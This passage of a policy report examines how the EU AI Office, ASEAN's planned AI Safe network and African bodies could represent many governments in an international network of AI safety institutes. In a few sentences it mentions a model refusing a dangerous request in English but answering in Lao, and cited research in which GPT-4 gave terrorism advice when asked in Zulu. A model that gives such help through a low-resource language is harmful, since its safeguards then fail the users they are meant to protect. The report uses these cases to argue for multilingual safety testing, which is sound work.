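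To help the unit, the Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel to carry out evaluations. In the summer of 2026 it announced a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who specialises in verifying and controlling AI-enabled systems. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the unit, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

The AI Office's spending on safety is harder to identify than a separate institute's, because the office belongs to a Commission department and works under that department's annual plan. The office started with €46.5 million, which the Commission moved from existing budgets, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 briefing from CFG, a Brussels think tank. That sum was for setting up the whole office, including its work on innovation and regulation, and is not a yearly budget for safety. Somewhat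 less than a third of the office's staff work on safety.

CFG doubted that the AI Office should be doing a safety institute's job. The office had a broader scope than any other body in the group, and the Commission had given it that job only after governments announced the Network. More than three months after its launch, the office still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit, while the British institute's predecessor had published its first progress report within 81 days. CFG suggested that the AI Office might do better to focus on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new scientific institution.

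CFG was right about the slow start, and the AI Office's modest role in the Network's joint tests fits CFG's argument. But if the EU separated the two jobs, the new scientific institution would have no power to demand access to a model unless EU lawmakers gave it one, and the AI Office would still need enough experts to understand the institution's findings. The EU could probably get much of the benefit of separation by hiring more testers and protecting their time from legal work.

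### France, Germany and Italy

France is a member of the Network alongside the EU, while Germany and Italy, which had also signed the Seoul statement, took part in the launch only through the EU. One likely reason is that France had a body that could take part. CFG listed a French AI evaluation centre, run by the national computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory LNE, among the more advanced institutes in 2024. It left out Germany and Italy because they had announced few details of their plans.

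But CFG left out Australia, Canada and South Korea for the same reason, and all three became members. The existing EU seat probably made it easier to leave Germany and Italy without their own. Australia had no regional body to attend in its place. If this is right, a country already covered by its region may find it harder to get its own seat, a drawback that the 2024 proposals did not mention.

France's double seat is legally workable because the Network's guidance is not binding. French officials can discuss how to test an AI agent without altering the AI Act. But France still has a duty of "sincere cooperation" under the EU treaties. In *Commission v Sweden* (2010), the Court of Justice ruled that Sweden had broken this duty by proposing, on its own, to add a chemical to an international list of banned pollutants while the member states were following a common strategy. France would run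 a similar risk if it campaigned in the Network against an agreed EU position. Where the EU has no agreed position, France can argue for its own. So far the Network has dealt mostly with technical details, on which the EU may well have no agreed position.

France gains a good deal from this arrangement because it hears the discussion directly, its own testers join the joint exercises, and it also has a vote on the AI Board. The other member states get a possible ally with more technical staff than most of them could afford, but France has no duty to consult them before it speaks.

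Germany is the clearest case of a member state creating an institute after the Network's launch, and it may soon be in the same position. If Germany joined, the EU and its members would hold three of eleven seats, and countries from other regions could fairly ask why Europe needs so many. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, set up in 2023, mainly enforces rules, so it is more a national regulator than an institute in the Network's sense.

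German membership could help or hurt the 25 states left with only the EU seat. It would bring more European expertise to the Network. But if the two largest member states could work directly in the Network, they would have less reason to care whether the AI Office represented anyone well. In autumn 2026, Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, which would help only if it included the countries that have none.

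Size and early interest do not guarantee a country a seat in the Network. Italy has about 59 million people and belongs to the G7, where it can raise AI safety with other leaders, but in the Network it depends on the AI Office, as Latvia does.

### Do the smaller states have any influence?

On paper, the EU's smaller member states have a lot of influence over AI safety. Germany, France and Italy contain nearly half of the EU's people but have only three of the 27 votes on the AI Board, whereas population counts in most votes on EU laws. The three countries can have at most nine of the scientific panel's 60 experts, far too few to pass an alert on their own or to block one that the other experts support.

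Small states can also lead the Board's discussions. Ireland chaired the September and November 2026 meetings because it held the rotating presidency of the Council. At the November meeting the Board endorsed new rules under which members will elect a chair for two years, as the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports. The longer term will give the chair more time to learn the subject and question the AI Office. But a country without allies might never be elected, whereas a six-month rotation would have given every country a turn within 14 years.

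The best example of a small state influencing European policy happened outside the Board, when Finland and Norway, which is not an EU member, led a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed it, and the EU backed it even though the US government opposed international regulation. Finland, which has fewer than six million people, seems to have succeeded through ordinary diplomacy, by finding partners and making a specific proposal. Any member state can do that without waiting for the AI Office to put an item on the agenda.

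There is less reason to think that small states shape what the AI Office does in the Network. The Commission's summary of the November Board meeting covers industrial strategy, driverless vehicles, national enforcement and a briefing on recent AI capabilities and incidents, but it does not mention the Network, even though the Network was about to work on how to evaluate agents. The September meeting did include recent developments in international AI policy, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026). Both accounts are short, and officials may have discussed the Network in a subgroup or by email. Still, a government would have trouble learning from these accounts what the AI Office had argued for on its behalf.

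A shortage of staff is probably a bigger obstacle than votes. A ministry with two people working on AI has to set up supervision of businesses at home, answer the Commission's consultations and prepare for the Board, which leaves little time for the Network's work. The delay in naming contact points suggests that many governments struggled with much simpler tasks. Their representatives will often base their votes on a briefing from the AI Office, which they are supposed to advise.

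Small EU states appear to get good information and a fair hearing on the EU's own rules, but to have much less control over what the EU does in the Network. They are still better off than similar countries elsewhere. Latvia's officials, for example, get regular briefings on what frontier models can do and have a legal right to ask for an investigation, while most countries without an institute have neither.

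### What other regions could copy

A regional body could easily copy several parts of the EU's arrangement. It could give each country one representative, elect a chair for two years and require its secretariat to tell every member what it is doing. It could also appoint a panel of independent experts, with a limit on the number from each country. Letting a third of the experts demand an answer from the secretariat would stop a cautious majority from suppressing a warning. Governments could agree to all of this in a declaration, without a treaty.

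Regional bodies elsewhere could also admit observers, as the AI Board did when Moldova first attended in September 2026. A government could then see how a body works before committing money or staff.

A group of ten governments could improve on the EU by writing down how their delegate should consult them, which the AI Act leaves to practice. A short rule could require the delegate to send members the Network's agenda in advance, collect their concerns and report back within two weeks. The ten governments might agree to this more easily than the EU could add it to its existing law.

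The power to compel companies is much harder to copy. It depends on a law that applies in every member state, a court that can make both governments and companies obey it, and the size of the market. The EU has about 450 million people, so a developer has strong reasons to answer the AI Office's questions and pay its fines. If a group of smaller or poorer countries passed the same law, companies might stop selling there rather than comply. A new body would also have to ask each government for money, while the EU could draw on existing budgets.

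A body can take part in the Network without such power, but it needs staff who can test models. The EU's experience suggests that these staff are hard to hire, even with a large budget and a legal mandate.

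## Can Southeast Asia's voluntary network do the same?

ASEAN has 11 members, and only Singapore has a seat in the Network. Once it opens, ASEAN AI Safe could pass information between the Network and the region's governments fairly quickly. It could speak for those governments only on questions they had already agreed on, and it has no power over AI companies. As of early December 2026, more than a year after the declaration, there was no public report of its launch.

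### What the leaders agreed

The leaders adopted the declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. It opens by stating a shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025). The network's functions include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and helping to develop national and regional safeguards, according to *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* by CADE, a project that helps civil society groups take part in digital policy. The network is voluntary and non-binding, and it must respect national sovereignty.

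The governments were worried about misinformation, fraud, harms that cross borders and the large differences in technical ability between them. These concerns are closer to everyday life than most of the Network's work on frontier models, but the two overlap. Online scams are a serious problem in Southeast Asia, and the Network's joint test of AI agents included fraud tasks.

AI Safe has a junior role within ASEAN, supporting two existing groups of officials, the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting and the Working Group on AI Governance. In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), the region's digital ministers put the working group in charge of cooperation on AI and named AI Safe as one of the mechanisms supporting it. They expected this cooperation to strengthen ASEAN's "collective voice in global AI governance".

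That phrase is the closest AI Safe comes to having a foreign role, and it falls well short of a mandate. None of the functions CADE lists involves negotiating for the members or speaking for them abroad. ASEAN as a whole is better placed to represent them. Its charter gives it legal personality, as the EU treaties do for the EU, and lets its Secretary-General present ASEAN's views to outsiders within limits the members set. The members have also agreed on a text about AI with an outside power before, in the joint statement on safe, secure and trustworthy AI that ASEAN (2024) issued with the United States in October 2024.

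So the digital ministers could give AI Safe a written mandate for the Network's technical discussions without a new treaty, but they would have to decide to do so.

### A launch that keeps slipping

The project began with Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025. Digital ministers endorsed the idea in Bangkok that January. A centre run by MyDIGITAL, a Malaysian government agency, then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025).

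*As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025), from the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, suggests building the network in three phases. Members would first agree on definitions, guidelines and ways to assess risk. They would then train people and run pilot projects, and only afterwards set up a lasting network that included companies and civil society. The governments announced the network first. In their declaration, they left the operating framework and a "sustainable funding model" to the digital ministers, and asked Malaysia, as lead proponent, to bring those ministers a formal proposal.

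Two months before the declaration, The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) reported that the first rollout would come by early 2026. After the digital ministers met in Hanoi in January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that they had endorsed the declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). But the leaders had already adopted the declaration three months earlier. Neither Gobind's statement nor the ministers' own text mentions an approved way to fund the network or specifies who would sit on a governing council or how it would make decisions.

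The date then moved again. In July 2026 ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, told a meeting in Shanghai that AI Safe "will be formally established within this year" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). The obvious occasion was the leaders' summit in Manila in November. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026) covers energy, food and a new digital trade agreement, and its *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) covers the handover of the chair to Singapore, but neither mentions AI Safe. The secretariat may have started work quietly, but a body that is supposed to be the region's contact point for AI safety would have little reason not to announce its opening.

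The Malaysian and ASEAN announcements contain no budget or staff numbers either, so an outside government would have almost no information for judging whether AI Safe could join a technical working group.

ASEAN governments have had less reason to hurry over AI safety than over digital trade. The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement is a legally binding digital trade agreement that covers the whole region. Ministers were still negotiating it in January 2026, signed it on 14 November and expect it to take effect in early 2027, so ASEAN's general slowness doesn't fully explain its pace on AI safety. Kao told the Shanghai meeting that the region's digital economy could reach $2 trillion by 2030, which helps to explain why governments made time for the trade agreement.

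### How eleven governments reach one position

Under its charter, ASEAN normally decides by consultation and consensus. A member with no opinion can stay silent and let a proposal pass, but one determined opponent can stop it, so officials usually rewrite a text until nobody objects. The charter lets leaders choose another way to settle a deadlock, but they are unlikely to discuss the details of testing AI agents at a summit.

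The charter also commits members not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. This would make it very difficult for AI Safe to investigate how a member government uses AI, such as to watch its critics or spread false stories before an election. Testing a foreign company's model raises no such problem. Since the Network mostly works on how to test models, non-interference should matter less there than in many of ASEAN's other activities.

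ISIS Malaysia compares the proposed network with the ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights, which it considers a partial success at combining the views of governments and civil society. But it warns that such a varied group can have conflicting interests and take a long time to decide. The commission also works by consensus, and human rights groups have long complained that it cannot properly investigate abuses. An AI safety network that could discuss incidents only when the government concerned agreed would have the same weakness.

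Some disagreements have lasted for years. The Straits Times' *Global powers converge on Manila as ASEAN summit kicks off* (2026) reported that a code of conduct for the South China Sea was still only "80%" complete, and that ASEAN was still excluding Myanmar's junta from its summits. Neither dispute closely resembles agreeing on a test method. The code also needs China's agreement, and territory is far more sensitive than automated scoring.

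Myanmar, however, raises a practical problem for a shared seat. Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* includes it among the ten states the declaration covers. If AI Safe's delegate received confidential test results, the other Network members would want to know whether the junta's officials would see them. Timor-Leste is not among the ten, although it joined ASEAN at the summit that adopted the declaration, so its role in the network also needs clarifying.

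Outside powers could also make it harder for the members to agree. During the Manila summit, Malaysia asked for more cooperation between ASEAN and China on AI rules and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). The next day, Donald Trump offered to work with ASEAN countries on superintelligence, according to The Star's *Trump offers to work with Asean on superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Four months earlier, Kao had described a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans".

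The United States belongs to the Network, but China does not. ASEAN governments generally try to keep good relations with both, so they may avoid any position in the Network that looks like taking a side. They could reduce this problem by limiting the delegate's mandate to technical questions. For example, members can disagree about whether native speakers should check automated scores without siding with either country.

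Competition for ASEAN's attention also has benefits. On the same day as Trump's offer, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to *ASEAN* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam. Japan has its own institute and a seat in the Network. If the partnership included training or early discussion of Network drafts, Southeast Asian governments would gain some of what a seat provides before AI Safe had one.

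### A Lao problem and a Singaporean institute

Suppose an official in Laos finds that a popular model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Lao, the same kind of fault that the Latvian officials found in the earlier example. The official could tell the Working Group on AI Governance. AI Safe's secretariat could warn the other members and ask whether the fault also appears in Thai, a closely related language.

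Someone would then have to test the model properly. Singapore's institute is the obvious candidate, since it helped lead the Network's joint tests, but it has no duty to help Laos or to take the problem to the Network. The developer could also ignore a letter from the secretariat, which cannot impose fines. Laos would still be better off than it is now, because a warning from several governments would probably get more attention from a company than a complaint from one small ministry.

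Singapore's income per person is roughly 40 times that of Laos, and the difference with Myanmar is larger still. But the shortage of experts extends well beyond ASEAN's poorest members. In a business bulletin that ASEAN (2024) published, Indonesia's communications ministry and MyDIGITAL both called governments' lack of technical capacity an obstacle to governing AI in the region. Cambodia was still working on a national AI governance framework in 2025, according to GovInsider's *Call for joint ASEAN effort to reap the benefits*. Skills and training are the first pillar of the Responsible AI Roadmap that ASEAN (2025) released in February of that year.

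AI Safe could find some of its experts through existing regional programmes. In its October 2025 summit statement, ASEAN (2025) counted more than 8,000 researchers and 140 laboratories in a regional scheme for sharing scientific talent. It also welcomed a new supercomputer in Bogor, Indonesia, which South Korea helped set up. These resources serve science in general, and few of the researchers are likely to have tested a frontier model. But finding a Lao or Burmese speaker who can judge a model's answers is much easier than finding someone with that experience, and a small secretariat with a good contact list could do it.

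### Does Singapore speak for its neighbours?

Singapore represents only itself in the Network, and no ASEAN text on AI Safe gives it the role of representing other ASEAN members there. It can still help them. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that grew out of a 2025 conference in Singapore, could give ASEAN governments a common language for cooperating on AI. It could also encourage universities in the region to take up safety research.

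In 2027 Singapore will also chair ASEAN. Under the ASEAN charter, the chair's duties include representing the organisation in building relations with outside partners, so for one year the same government will have a seat in the Network and a formal role in speaking for the region. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has chosen "deeper integration, wider partnerships" as the theme. In Manila he talked mostly about a single market, and it is unclear how much attention AI safety will get.

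As chair, Singapore cannot invent a common position on AI, but it could quite easily send the Network's drafts on evaluating agents to the AI working group, collect comments and pass them on, noting which governments disagreed. None of this requires AI Safe to be open or any member to give up control of its policy. If this worked, the members would have a tested procedure to give the new secretariat.

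There are two reasons for caution. The chair passes to another country after a year, possibly just as the officials have learned the job. Singapore's neighbours may also suspect it of presenting its own priorities as the region's, especially if it writes the summary of their comments. It would help if AI Safe's secretariat in Kuala Lumpur wrote that summary, once it has the staff.

### Malaysia as host

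Malaysia has done more than any other government to create AI Safe and plans to host its permanent secretariat, so at least one government would be embarrassed if the network failed. But the small office may depend heavily on Malaysian money and goodwill, and other members could reasonably worry about Malaysia's influence on what it studies.

Asking every member to pay would be fairer but more difficult. Members contribute equal amounts to the main ASEAN Secretariat, whatever their wealth. If AI Safe copied this rule and sought about $10 million a year, which CSIS found typical of the more established institutes in 2024, each of the 11 members would owe about $900,000. Singapore could pay this easily, but Laos or Timor-Leste might well refuse. A fee of $50,000 each would raise only $550,000, enough for a secretariat that organises meetings but not for a serious testing team. Contributions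 based on income would solve part of the problem, though the largest payers would probably expect more say.

Funding could also come from outside the region. Japan has promised $100 million for scientific cooperation with ASEAN, and in the Hanoi declaration the digital ministers encouraged outside partners to help with financing. The funder would need to accept that AI Safe might criticise a model made by a company from the funder's own country.

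Malaysian national bodies could support the secretariat. The government set up the National AI Office in 2024 to coordinate AI policy, according to Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act*. Tech for Good Institute's *Malaysia’s role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia* describes working groups that the office formed on subjects including AI safety. This is mostly policy work, but a Malaysian AI safety institute with its own testers could lend staff to the secretariat and check models in Malay while other countries handled their own languages.

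But a national institute could take people and money away from the regional network. The region has few qualified testers, and a finance ministry that has just paid for a national institute may see no reason to pay for AI Safe as well. If the institute then got its own seat in the Network, as Germany's may, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar could lose their strongest ally in seeking a regional seat.

More national institutes would probably strengthen AI Safe, because a secretariat without testers can do little more than pass on documents. The members should settle the terms early, while Malaysia still needs their support for its role as host. Each national institute could promise a small share of its staff time to neighbours without an institute, and agree to report back to them from any Network meeting it attends.

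### Is a looser network the better choice?

The most obvious argument for a voluntary network is that no country had to change its laws to join. ASEAN took nine months to go from endorsing the project to adopting the declaration, whereas the EU took more than three years to negotiate and pass the AI Act. However, this comparison is too favourable to ASEAN, because the Act created enforceable duties and AI Safe has still not opened more than nine months after ASEAN adopted the declaration.

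The argument from sovereignty is more convincing. Southeast Asia includes democracies, one-party states, an absolute monarchy and a country under military control. Their governments would not hand power over AI to a regional commission, and some might not want their neighbours to have a vote in one. Their laws differ too. Vietnam's parliament passed an AI law in December 2025, while Singapore has relied more on voluntary guidance. A loose network lets both governments use the same tests and draw different legal conclusions from the results.

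Countries can also choose the projects that suit them. For example, Thailand and Laos could work on their related languages while Indonesia and Malaysia studied scams. Neither project would have to wait for all 11 governments to join. The members would need to agree in advance that countries taking part in such a project speak only for themselves.

The network's disadvantages appear when someone has to pay or comply. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports on a panel that discussed how countries such as Singapore and Malaysia could pool their resources and use their markets to influence AI safety, with ASEAN's network as an example. The idea has some merit because ASEAN has nearly 700 million people, considerably more than the EU. But developers face separate governments with separate rules, and AI Safe cannot threaten to keep a model out of the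 regional market. Its members would have to make that threat themselves, and a company could offer better terms to whichever government withdrew it.

The same panel thought the next 12 to 24 months would be critical for setting up effective AI safety governance. The regional priorities that Brookings published in 2025, based on developments in 11 countries, cover the next five years. That is a sensible period for training officials and building laboratories, but far too long to wait for a list of contacts or a way to send warnings between governments. A voluntary network should be able to provide these basic arrangements in its first few months.

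For now, AI Safe could not make full use of a seat in the Network. The associate status that Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed would suit it much better. A named contact in Kuala Lumpur could attend working groups, send drafts to 11 governments and report their different views. Even that would require Malaysia and its partners to open the secretariat and pay for someone who understands evaluations.

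## What exists or is proposed in Africa, Latin America and other regions?

Kenya is the only African member of the Network, but several larger organisations could represent groups of African states. By late 2026 the continent also had an advisory AI council, a university-based safety project and a few new national agencies. The shared testing institute that many African researchers wanted was apparently still a proposal.

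### Who could speak for African states?

The African Union (AU) has by far the widest membership, with 55 states. It has been a permanent member of the G20 since 2023, so its officials have experience of representing many governments from one seat. Under the AU's founding treaty, heads of state decide by consensus, or by a two-thirds majority if they cannot agree. Unlike in ASEAN, a single opposing state therefore could not block a mandate.

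African Union (AU) governments approved a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Its objectives for 2030 include making AI systems safe and secure, sharing resources among members and giving Africa a part in shaping global AI governance. According to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, the strategy also calls for an annual conference on AI safety and an expert group on how AI affects peace and security. The AU has since appointed the experts. But the strategy leaves its core projects until 2028 and depends on member states to turn its principles into law.

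The African Union (AU) does not always attend the meetings where it could speak for its members. According to Tombe and Kilungu (2026) in *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, 17 African countries took part in international talks on autonomous weapons in 2024 and the EU sent representatives, but the AU did not. Only 25 African states belong to the weapons convention under which the talks are held, so an AU delegate could have raised the concerns of the other 30.

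The Africa AI Council has a much narrower job, which is to make recommendations. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies, formally established it in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The alliance's board includes 42 African heads of state. Seven of the council's 15 members are the technology ministers of Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe, so most of the alliance's governments have no minister on it.

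The council's eight independent members include Google's managing director for sub-Saharan Africa and Microsoft's head of government affairs for Africa. Their presence may be useful when the council discusses data centres. It would be a serious problem if the council instructed a delegate to the Network, because both companies develop models that testers might need to criticise. The council could let only its ministers instruct the delegate, but then seven governments would speak for more than 40.

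The AU also recognises eight regional economic communities, some with stronger legal powers than the AU. The East African Community, for example, has its own legislature and court, and its laws take precedence over national ones on matters within its treaty. Kenya belongs to it and could pass its members' comments to the Network. But the community's leaders decide by consensus, and two of its eight members, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, have been in conflict over eastern Congo.

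| Body | Who belongs | Authority | Main weakness as a holder of the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | 55 states | Can adopt common positions | Depends on members to carry out its AI strategy |
| Africa AI Council | Seven ministers and eight independent members | Can only advise | Includes people from AI companies |
| East African Community | Eight states | Can pass regional laws | Needs consensus among divided governments |

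### A task force under the Africa AI Council

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) made the most practical proposal for a mandate in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, a Brookings brief published before the council had any members. They suggested that the council immediately bring together African AI safety experts in a temporary working group. The group would draft a common African position, advise the council and represent it in international forums. It would need little money at first because the experts already existed and could keep their jobs.

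The brief cites the Network as an example of a discussion that excluded Africa, although Kenya had been a member since the launch. The complaint makes more sense if it is about mandates, since nobody attended on behalf of the whole continent. Wiaterek and colleagues were particularly worried that Africa would miss out on information about risks that other governments would not voluntarily share with outsiders.

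The council would then create a permanent task force with a larger role. Its staff would check whether AI models used in Africa met the task force's safety standards, study how AI risks appear in particular countries, and help governments set up national units. As those units became more capable, they would take over local testing, and the task force would become a forum for exchanging results. This is a sensible way to handle competition for staff between national and regional bodies, because the regional body plans from the start to hand work over to the national units.

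Wiaterek and colleagues did not choose a host or name a funder, but they suggested building on existing research groups, such as the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute. An expert group can start without a budget, but a task force that tests models must fund salaries and computing power every year. According to the brief, even the council relied on partner organisations, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to develop its strategy and provide its secretariat.

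The council is organised differently from what the brief recommended. It first met in person in Barcelona in March 2026, during a telecoms trade fair, where a Smart Africa director described progress on coordinating policy and training people (Wolfenden, 2026, *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*). By December it had six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). None of the groups is devoted to safety, though the governance group could take it up.

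The AI Leaders Collective, which Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched on 1 December 2026, may make that easier. It will bring together officials, researchers and companies for short projects, each on a single question from one of the working groups. If the governance group asked how African governments should respond to the Network's plans for testing agents, participants could draft a position in weeks. That would achieve most of what Wiaterek and colleagues wanted from their temporary group.

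### An African AI safety institute

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, published in August 2025, starts from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of government rules, government action and work by other organisations on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. The survey found no evidence of any of the three in 30 of the 41 African countries it covered, and found all three only in Kenya. The researchers stopped collecting data in November 2023, so the figures exclude later policies such as South Africa's 2024 draft framework.

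The paper proposes five measures:

- a policy approach that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI Safety Institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- an annual AU forum on AI safety and security

The institute would test AI models developed in Africa, study risks on the continent and advise governments. It would also try to get enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Starting with local models is understandable, because Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers. But most of the AI models that Africans use come from abroad, so an institute that tested only local models would miss much of the risk and have little to contribute to the Network.

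The early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio. Existing monitoring often misses hate speech in languages such as Oromo. But a government could use the same tools to track its critics, and the paper reports activists' fears about facial recognition in Uganda and Zimbabwe. An independent institute would therefore be a much safer operator than a security ministry. The language tests carry less risk and would be useful to the Network, but 25 languages is a small start. A speaker in the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025) put the number of African languages at more than 2,000.

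The AU forum would come closest to giving a delegate a mandate. The AU Commission, the union's secretariat, would run it for at least ten years. The forum would agree on model laws, publish a yearly report, and negotiate with AI companies for better terms and safeguards on behalf of African users. A company that ignores a single country such as Malawi might listen to 55 governments negotiating together. Because the forum would meet only once a year, it would need a small committee to instruct a delegate between sessions.

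The paper does not say who would host or fund the institute. As a result of the paper, its lead organisation, a South African research group, partnered with the University of Cape Town to establish an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), the hub has a multi-year grant from Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry.

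A university hub can do research and train testers, but it cannot speak for governments. It also depends on donors, who may change their priorities. Much of the other money for this work comes from abroad. Japan, for example, is funding a project on AI and cyber security governance across Africa, which a peacekeeping training centre in Accra runs with the UN Development Programme (allAfrica, *Kaiptc Launches Continental Ai Cyber Security Project*, 2026). Canada, Britain and Japan are members of the Network, so they could reasonably help the people they fund to take part in its work.

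The University of Cape Town is also trying to reduce the shortage of computing power. Jonathan Shock, who directs its AI initiative and co-wrote the African Agenda paper, announced an African Compute Initiative at a panel in February 2026. It will give researchers at universities across the continent access to shared processors and cloud services, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). Safety researchers will have to compete with other researchers for access, but they won't need to build their own data centre.

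### The ACTS institute and the Lomé proposal

The African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS), a think tank in Nairobi, launched an AI institute in 2025. It is meant to help African Union governments write policies and make their laws more compatible, and to develop AI tools for farming, health and education. It also planned to hold annual AI safety summits. At the launch, an EU official mentioned €500.5 million in European research funding, but that sum covers 24 research areas and is not a grant to the institute.

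ACTS could train officials whom an African delegate would later consult. But the tasks it announced did not include testing frontier models, so it would partner with an AI safety institute and could not easily replace one. Its safety summits might also duplicate the AU conference. The AU could avoid this by asking ACTS to organise that conference, which would give the think tank a clear role and save the AU some work.

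Lassina Zerbo, a former prime minister of Burkina Faso, proposed a much more powerful body at a peace and security forum in Lomé, Togo, in October 2025. This single African agency would set AI standards, coordinate technical help and act quickly when AI threatens security. Zerbo used to run the organisation that monitors the world for nuclear tests, so he knows how a shared technical body can serve many governments. The forum did not agree on a host or a budget for it.

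TechTrendsKE's *There Is Momentum for an African AI Authority* suggests that the authority should check high-risk uses of AI, keep a public register of high-risk models and have emergency powers to coordinate the response to cross-border attacks. These powers would require a treaty or at least changes in national law. The article also considers a weaker body that depends on donors and publishes best practices, and a slow AU institute that falls behind the technology. Its preferred option is a small central office with shared computing centres in several regions.

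The small office seems the most realistic of these, but it still needs reliable electricity and internet. About 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity. This is a bigger problem for enforcing rules in every member country than for testing models, which a team can do on rented computers abroad. An agency could therefore start with testing and advice while governments argue about its legal powers.

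Some governments are acting before a continental body is set up. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, 2026). In October, the Eswatini Standards Authority and the company AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre, which also aims to serve the wider region. It plans a laboratory to test AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure (allAfrica, *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*, 2026).

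Eswatini has only about 1.2 million people, and its centre will begin by modernising the standards authority's operations. The laboratory is still a proposal, and certification will have to wait for validated test methods and qualified staff. But the centre has an official host, which the continental plans lack. Its summit in Mbabane in July 2027 would be a good time to ask whether neighbouring governments want to share the laboratory and its costs.

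### Kenya's seat

Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology, represents Kenya in the Network. Kenya's contributions to the joint tests include work in Kiswahili, which is also widely spoken in Tanzania, Uganda and eastern Congo. This work can help those countries, but Kenya has no mandate from them and doesn't have to tell them what it learns.

Thigo wants African countries to work together. At the February 2026 panel he told them to "stop competing" over who builds the best data centres, and said that many governments think AI simply means ChatGPT. He also wanted African scientists to have access to AI models for safety research. These are reasonable requests in the Network, but other African governments might ask for other things, such as protection against online scams or cheaper access to models.

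Kenya could ask them through its technology minister, William Kabogo, who sits on the Africa AI Council. If Thigo passed him the Network's drafts, Kabogo could collect comments from the other ministers and the council's working groups. The two officials work in different parts of the Kenyan government, so they would have to agree on this first. Thigo could still leave out any comment that Kenya disliked, unless the AU or Smart Africa also gave him written instructions.

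Other governments may also wonder how openly Kenya would discuss the misuse of AI by states. Tombe and Kilungu describe how networks of accounts used AI-generated images to promote pro-government messages during Kenya's 2024 tax protests. A delegate who answers to a president is unlikely to raise such a case at an international meeting. The problem is not unique to Kenya, and an AU delegate who needed the support of 55 governments might be even more careful.

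### National oversight or shared capacity?

Tombe and Kilungu argue that the most urgent task is at the national level, because people experience AI's harms in a particular country and their own government sometimes causes those harms. Several African states have AI task forces or councils, but these are government bodies with limited powers. Tombe and Kilungu therefore call for independent national institutions that can investigate both governments and companies. A state short of money could give this job to an existing institution and make it independent.

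Wiaterek and colleagues emphasise speed and cost. They note that other experts recommend spending 12 to 24 months or more building national AI governance, and think few countries can respond quickly enough alone. The Stimson brief's own figures support this view. It lists 13 African countries with a national AI strategy and 14 that are preparing one, but has no information for another 23. A government that has not yet written a strategy is unlikely to hire people who can evaluate a frontier model.

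The two briefs are mostly about different jobs, so they disagree less than they seem to. A model that gives dangerous instructions in Zulu does so in both South Africa and Eswatini, so one team can test it for both. But whether the police in either country misuse facial recognition depends on local laws and courts, and a regional body run by governments would be a poor investigator. Even the Stimson brief recommends that the AU help countries build compatible rules. The remaining conflict is over scarce money and experts, and the case for sharing them is strongest for testing.

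The Zulu case comes from research cited by Wiaterek and colleagues, in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when researchers asked in Zulu. Newer models may no longer have that fault, but the example shows why the Network needs African language experts even if its members care only about the most extreme dangers.

Africans also disagree about which dangers should come first. Thigo accepts that some scientists should study rogue AI, but he considers threats to democracy, social harmony and human agency the real existential risks for Africa. Wiaterek and colleagues cite possible human extinction as one reason to act. The African Agenda paper also covers job losses, electronic waste and water shortages. The Network has narrowed its work to measuring AI systems, so an African delegate could not pursue all of these concerns there, and the continent would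 need the UN or other forums for the rest.

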